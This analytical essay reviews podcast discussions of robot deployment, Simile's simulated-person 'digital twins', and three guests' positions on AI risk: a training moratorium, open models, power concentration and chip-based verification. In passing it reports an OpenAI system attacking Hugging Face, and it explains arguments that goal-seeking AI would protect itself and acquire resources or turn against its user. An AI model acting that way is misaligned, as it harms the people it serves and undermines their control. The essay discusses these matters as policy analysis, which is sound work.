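The best argument for selling sooner, from the same summary, is that real deployments expose limits that benchmarks miss. They also supply the data Hausman wants. Laboratories can stage many tasks, but they can't easily reproduce situations like a tired worker leaving a crate in the wrong place.

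Pete Florence spent about two minutes of his episode on balancing general intelligence with commercial deployment. His company, Generalist, may be able to do both. It adapts its base model to a customer's work with about an hour of demonstrations, according to *Generalist's Deployment Data Flywheel* by the investment-research firm Sacra, though that hour doesn't include the time needed to fit a robot into a factory. If each installation also improves the base model, the next one should take less work, but Sacra treats this as an open question. Skild, a competitor, puts distribution first, according to Sacra's *Race to Supply Robot Brains*, so the companies' results may eventually show which order works better.

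Customers also impose discipline. Botha was an executive at PayPal in June 2000, when it was spending $14 million a month and had seven months of money left. The same managers who had spent freely then fixed the fraud losses and the pricing, and revenue rose from $15 million that year to $105 million the next. He worries that AI companies with too much money will put off such decisions. But PayPal already had a product that worked, and running short of money doesn't help a company make its robots more dexterous. I think Hausman is right to refuse customers who want a separate system built for them, but would be wrong to turn away those who would use the general model and report where it fails.

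### Selling simulated people

Joon Sung Park's company, Simile, charges clients to ask questions of simulated people while it builds a general model of human behavior. Park, its co-founder and chief executive, has raised more than $300 million, most recently at a $2 billion valuation. He said on Latent Space's *Simulation* that market research is already a $100 billion industry.

A client names a population, such as Californians in their twenties and thirties. Simile recruits and pays real people from it, with their consent, and asks them about their lives. It adds records of what people do, such as purchases, and results from randomized trials, which show how changing one thing affects behavior. In some of its own experiments, people shop in an online store and receive what they buy, so their choices have consequences. Simile uses this data to train its models and to build a "digital twin"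 of each person. The client then types in questions for the twins or sends them to a website, and gets their answers.

CVS Health, the American pharmacy company, describes in *The Flight Simulator for Management* how it uses the twins, drawing on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 people. Before launching a pet-prescription service, its researchers used them to develop and test six marketing ideas in three days, instead of two to three months. CVS, a client that promotes the method, reports that simulations have matched its known findings up to 95% of the time, which is the best result, not the average. It still relies on live studies for high-stakes choices.

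The best-known evidence is Park's *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each, and the researchers put each transcript into an LLM's prompt to make a twin of that person. The participants and their twins then took the same surveys and experiments, and the participants repeated theirs two weeks later. Park's main result, 85%, is the rate at which the twins matched participants' answers divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers and the twins match 68%, the score is 68/80, or 85%.

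*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from interviews alone scored 83% on a general social survey, against 74% for twins that knew only demographics such as age and income. On economic games, the interview twins scored 66%. Park pitches Simile as capturing what people do and not only what they say, yet the twins did worst on the games, which come closest to real choices. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, chosen to match the population on certain traits, but people willing to talk to a machine for two hours may still differ from everyone else. The study also tested an LLM with a transcript in its prompt, not the models that Simile now trains and sells.

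In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test, with 19 new studies and 164 outcomes. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared each twin with the person it was based on.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
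| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The extra questions added almost nothing to accuracy, though they helped somewhat to tell people apart. For estimating a group's average answer, the twins were about as good as a survey of ten people. The study didn't test Simile's twins, and twins built from interviews or with specially trained models may do better. But Peng and colleagues point out that the data from Park's study isn't public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews had already revealed of the later answers.

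Businesses usually care more about groups than individuals, and twins are better at predicting groups. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) found that twins improved the match with the overall spread of answers but remained poor at predicting individuals. They did worst on subjective questions and rare responses. This is a problem for Simile, whose clients often come to it to learn about small groups that are hard to reach.

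Park measures group results by total variation distance, the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the real results. He said in Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale* that a distance below 0.15 is strong evidence for a decision. That threshold is too loose when preferences are closely split. If 55% of real customers prefer the first of two designs but 41% of simulated customers do, the distance is 0.14, below the threshold, yet the client would pick the wrong design.

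Simile's costly data may not be necessary for simple surveys. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports distances of about 0.06 on opinion surveys, both for a small model that runs on a laptop and for Anthropic's Claude with a few examples in its prompt. Neither used interviews. Park says that leading general models reach only 50% to 60% accuracy on the general population and as little as 20% on niche groups. The two sets of figures come from different measures and questions, so they may not conflict, but they suggest that Simile's advantage, if it has one, is in simulating niche groups and real behavior.

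Simile could show that advantage by publishing its forecasts of sales or prescription refills before a launch, then comparing both its forecasts and an ordinary LLM's with the results. Park simulated his conversation with Gabriele before they met, but Gabriele wrote that he didn't know how closely he had followed the simulation.

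## What guests said about AI risk and who should control AI

Reid Hoffman, Vincent Weisser and Jaan Tallinn all have money in AI, but they disagree sharply about how to handle its dangers. Hoffman wants people to use AI as soon as they can, Weisser wants many more groups to be able to build it, and Tallinn wants developers to stop training more powerful models. Most episodes spend little time on risk, and Gabriele's descriptions summarize these positions in a sentence or two. Hoffman and Tallinn have explained their reasoning at greater length elsewhere.

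### Hoffman's case for using it

Hoffman came on the show in April 2025, soon after publishing the book *Superagency*. His main belief, according to the episode description in The Generalist's *How AI Will Enhance Human Potential, Not Replace It* (2025), is that AI will increase human agency, meaning people's ability to make choices and act on them. At a public event that January, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), he defined superagency as what people get when a technology gives a new power to everyone around them as well as to them. A car, for example, lets its owner travel farther, but it also lets a doctor drive to a sick child who can't travel.

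Hoffman argues that people feared the printing press, electricity and the car would take away their control over their lives, but each gave them more. He thinks AI is the same kind of technology, so he counts delay as a harm. In January 2025 he could already foresee a medical assistant on every smartphone that was better than the average family doctor and cost less than $5 an hour. He blamed any suffering before its release on people's failure to build it faster.

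His biggest worry about AI is the transition. He doesn't expect it to be smooth, because nearly a century of religious war followed the printing press. He calls himself a "bloomer", someone who wants to speed AI up while paying attention to its risks, unlike the "zoomers", who only want speed.

The April episode has a ten-minute chapter on regulation. At the January event, Hoffman said a regulator should name a harm, decide how to measure it, have auditors check the company's figures, and charge fees that rise with the damage. A social network might pay almost nothing if one person saw a terrorist video, more if 10,000 did, and still more if 100,000 did. The company would decide how to prevent the harm. He would reserve outright bans for severe, large-scale harm. He worries first about terrorists, criminals and hostile states.

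Such fees suit harms that start small and can be measured. They do little to deter a company from risking a rare disaster, because it can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 billion, so it may find the gamble worthwhile.

A bigger problem with the comparison to earlier technologies is that an AI agent that pursues goals might use its abilities against its user. Printing presses and cars have no goals of their own, so the power they add goes to whoever uses them. Hoffman's own definition of AGI makes this risk hard to dismiss, since he described a system that can set its own goals across a broad range of tasks and carry them out. People's experience with cars and presses isn't evidence of how they would fare alongside such a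 system.

At the January event, Hoffman summarized this worry fairly and replied that it wasn't clear anyone would ever build a superintelligence. That reply is weaker after the progress of 2026, and his view has shifted. In *AI for All Americans* (2026), published in September, he called the risk of extinction "genuine". He also applauded a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow advances in the most powerful models. But in Lichtenberg's *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year* (2026), from December, he again argued against slowing down, saying it doesn't make anyone better at predicting the future.

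Hoffman may be right about prediction, but a slower pace would also give people time to react. He likes to cite seatbelts as a rule that came from watching what cars did, but American federal seatbelt rules took effect in 1968, about sixty years after the Model T. Learning from accidents works only if the accidents are survivable and people have time to study one version before the next arrives.

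### Weisser's case for many superintelligences

Weisser worries about what happens if alignment succeeds. As Gabriele describes it, he fears AI that is perfectly aligned with the interests of a small group of institutions. The argument runs as follows:

1. A perfectly aligned AI serves whoever controls it, and their interests may conflict with everyone else's.
2. If only a few institutions can build the most advanced AI, they will control it.
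3. If many groups have systems of similar strength, each system can keep the others in check.
4. Open tools for training AI are therefore safer than leaving the work to a few laboratories.

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo worries about the concentration of power. If one to five companies each run a million copies of their best few models, he says, about ten minds will decide almost everything. He adds that whoever controls all the AIs won't need other people. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, workers and taxpayers, who could sometimes refuse to cooperate, and AI could remove that limit on their power.

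But Kokotajlo also says that nobody can yet choose the values of those ten minds, because nobody has solved alignment. If he is right, opening up the training tools could produce many misaligned systems, which might keep one another in check without protecting people. Similarly, rival European powers at the Berlin Conference in the 1880s agreed on rules for claiming African territory without inviting any African state.

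Weisser's case is good if defenders can usually defeat an attack, but poor if some attacks succeed before anyone can respond. Suppose each system has a 0.1% chance per year of attempting something catastrophic, independently of the others. With 1,000 systems, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The other systems would have to stop 99.9% of attempts to bring the risk back to that of a single system. Weisser could reply that this leaves out what a monopoly's owner might do. If there is a 20% chance that a sole owner would use the system to seize power, and that would be as bad as a catastrophic attack, the many systems would need to stop only about 78% of attempts to be safer. Systems trained in similar ways may also fail together, which would make them worse at stopping attacks.

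Openness is also hard to reverse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), people can copy them, remove the safety training and keep using the model after the developer finds a flaw. Hoffman spent eleven years on the board of Mozilla, which makes open-source software, but he told the Council on Foreign Relations that while anyone can read open-source code and improve its safety, publishing weights lets people use a model without helping them analyze it. He overstates this, since outside researchers need the weights to study a model's inner workings. However, what they learn can't fix the copies already in circulation.

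In December, Hoffman pointed to attacks that had heated supermarket refrigerators across France in October. He thought the attackers had probably used open-weight models with their safety limits removed, though he said he had no inside information. According to Lichtenberg, France blamed a cyber unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denied it.

Weisser's company, Prime Intellect, builds open infrastructure for training and running AI models, so it benefits when more organizations train their own, whether or not that makes anyone safer. His belief in openness seems to predate the business, because he had already helped raise about $40 million for unconventional research through decentralized science, a movement to fund work outside the usual institutions. A harder problem for his argument is that a university can download every tool Prime Intellect makes and still lack the tens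 of thousands of processors that a leading model may need. The company began with distributed computing, which combines processors in different places, and his argument would be much stronger if small owners could pool enough of them to compete.

Military deterrence already relies on rivals keeping one another in check. Trae Stephens, a guest in May 2025, co-founded Anduril, which makes autonomous aircraft and other weapons that use AI. He argues that military AI is a deterrent because enemies have less reason to attack a country that can defeat them quickly and cheaply. If democracies refuse to build such weapons, other governments may gain the advantage. Unlike Weisser, Stephens wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead, and Anduril earns money from the weapons that would keep them there. Deterrence also requires knowing who attacked and having time to decide how to respond.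 Autonomous weapons can shorten that time, and a country that risks fewer of its own soldiers may be more willing to start a war.

### Tallinn's case for a moratorium

Tallinn became interested in AI risk in 2008 through reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first alignment researchers. After a four-hour meeting with him in 2009, Tallinn began donating to Yudkowsky's organization, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

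His argument starts from developers' use of AI to build better AI. On *Manifold*, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, he described a future in which AI no longer needs human help and may find humans too slow. He compared people in that future to the many species that humans have driven extinct, mostly by taking land and food for themselves and seldom out of hatred.

This answers Hoffman's comparison with the car if AI systems do develop aims that conflict with ours. Gabriele linked the October 2026 episode to *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro. It argues that a system with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal. The argument shows why such behavior would be useful to a system, but not how often training produces it.

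Tallinn told Gabriele he was less surprised than most people when an OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gabriele also linked to an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whose headline attributes the attack to human decisions instead of rogue AI. In Lehmann's *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026), Kaplan questions what such incidents prove. Tallinn's view and the *Bulletin* headline are compatible, because people decide what access a system gets and the system can still use it in ways they never intended. They suggest different remedies, though. If careless decisions were the whole problem, better procedures would be enough, but Tallinn expects dangerous motivations to matter more as systems become more capable.

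Gabriele writes that Tallinn's estimate of the risk has changed, and a chapter title describes him as "more optimistic now", but neither gives a figure or a reason. Tallinn sounded much more pessimistic two months later, when he told the BBC he expected "extinction in the next few years" if humans don't keep AI under control (reported in Dina, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, 2026).

Both statements can be true because the warning is conditional. Suppose he thinks losing control would almost certainly be fatal, but has lowered his estimate of the chance of losing it from, say, 80% to 60%. He would be more optimistic but could still say what he told the BBC. He did see some progress, since he approved of the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. But he also said that no government had realized what was about to happen.

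He proposes an immediate moratorium on training frontier models, the most capable ones, while people keep using existing ones. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, he said the laboratories talk about coordinating and being careful but never say when they will do it. He argued that a pause would give them a reason to find more responsible ways of building AI.

Hoffman objects in *AI for All Americans* that a moratorium needs unrealistic global cooperation, and that without such cooperation power would pass to less accountable actors, including China. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reports that other critics suspect large developers of calling for rules to protect their lead. That suspicion is somewhat plausible here, because a ban on training would stop newcomers from catching up while Anthropic, in which Tallinn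 has invested, kept selling its current models. But the ban would also stop Anthropic from building better models, so it would be an odd plan if Tallinn's main aim were to get richer.

### How verification through hardware could work

Tallinn's answer to the problem of cooperation is to verify an agreement through the hardware. Advanced AI chips come from very few factories, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find software. Published designs differ, but a typical one would work like this:

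1. Governments register each advanced chip at the factory and record which data center receives it.
2. A secure part of the chip keeps a record of its work and signs it with a secret key, so that inspectors can tell which chip produced the record and whether anyone has altered it.
3. Inspectors look for signs of training. Training a large model usually means that thousands of chips exchange data constantly for weeks, while answering users' requests needs much smaller groups.
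4. Inspectors repeat a random sample of the declared work to check that the results match the records.
5. If chips are missing or records don't match, other countries demand an inspection or stop supplying chips.

This is possible because of the size of a training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A country would struggle to hide that many chips and their power supply.

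But training is becoming more efficient. Dina describes a post in which Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If better methods cut the computing tenfold, 2,900 chips could do the same training in the same time. A government could also hide chips bought before registration began, make its own without the secure part, or tamper with the ones it has.

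Inspectors would also find it hard to tell training from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers to be scored, which looks much like serving customers. Jared Kaplan warned that a limit based only on how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning would push laboratories to do more of it, which he thinks may be riskier. Tallinn's moratorium would have to cover reinforcement learning too.

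His plan also conflicts with Weisser's. If distributed computing lets people train leading models on processors scattered across many buildings, inspectors can't rely on finding a few enormous clusters. Gabriele and Tallinn also discussed kill switches and their limits. A switch built into chips could stop a forbidden training run, but not a copy of the model running on other hardware. Whoever held the switch would also have power over everyone else's AI, which is the kind of concentration Weisser fears.

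Verification would still be useful if it caught only the largest secret projects, because these are the most likely to produce a big jump in ability. It would gain time, which is all a moratorium needs at first, but it would become less effective each year as training became cheaper.

### Would Anthropic have raised the money anyway?

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round while believing that unchecked AI development could kill everyone. According to Gabriele, Tallinn reasons that his money displaced venture capital and didn't create the company, and that his stake gives him influence and profits that help fund safety work. He asked Amodei to collect competing term sheets (short documents stating how much an investor offers and at what price) before accepting his investment.

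A serious offer for the same amount would be good evidence that Anthropic could have raised that round without Tallinn. It would be weaker evidence if the other investors already knew he was interested, since investors often follow one another. Most of the terms in such an offer are not binding, so an investor can also back out. Investor Anj Midha says that 21 of the 22 venture firms he introduced to Anthropic turned it down, according to Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*. If those introductions were for the round Tallinn led, replacing him would have been harder than his defense implies, though one willing firm can be enough.

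A term sheet can't show where the displaced money went. A venture firm that loses a deal still has its money and may invest it in another AI laboratory. Anthropic would then have the same funds as it would have had without Tallinn, a competitor would have more, and Tallinn's investment would have increased total spending on AI after all.

Tallinn's claims to be influential and to be replaceable are also in tension. If Amodei could easily have taken someone else's money, he could also have refused any conditions Tallinn set. Tallinn could still have gained whatever say the other investor would have had. That fits his aim, stated in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, to "displace money that doesn't care". But in that April 2023 interview, he also said "Plan A failed" and complained of people who were concerned in private but avoided acting in public.

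The profits are a better defense. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 index on December 21, 2026, and an investor from its first round can probably sell shares for far more than he paid. Whether the profits make up for any help he gave Anthropic depends on how much safety research they fund and whether it comes in time.

### Aims, owners or delay

Hoffman, Weisser and Tallinn disagree most about where the main danger comes from. Tallinn thinks it comes from the aims of the AI systems, while Weisser thinks it comes from the few people who may own them. Hoffman worries most about a painful transition, but he argues against holding AI back because delay would postpone its benefits and could let less accountable countries get ahead.

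The other two positions depend on whether developers can control an AI's aims. If they can't, it makes little difference who owns a superintelligence, since the owner can't control it either, and using it sooner only causes the harm earlier. If they can, Tallinn loses his main reason for a moratorium, and Weisser's question about ownership becomes urgent. Nobody has shown that today's methods will work on systems much more capable than people, which favors Tallinn's caution even if one thinks his timetable is too short.

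Caution would also mean giving up less than Hoffman suggests. The medical assistant he foresaw in January 2025 could go ahead under Tallinn's moratorium, because people could keep building products on existing models. The moratorium would hold back things that need better models, perhaps including some of the cancer drugs that Hoffman's company Manas is looking for. Hoffman's stronger objection is that China might keep training models while America stopped. How serious that risk is depends on how well inspectors can track chips.
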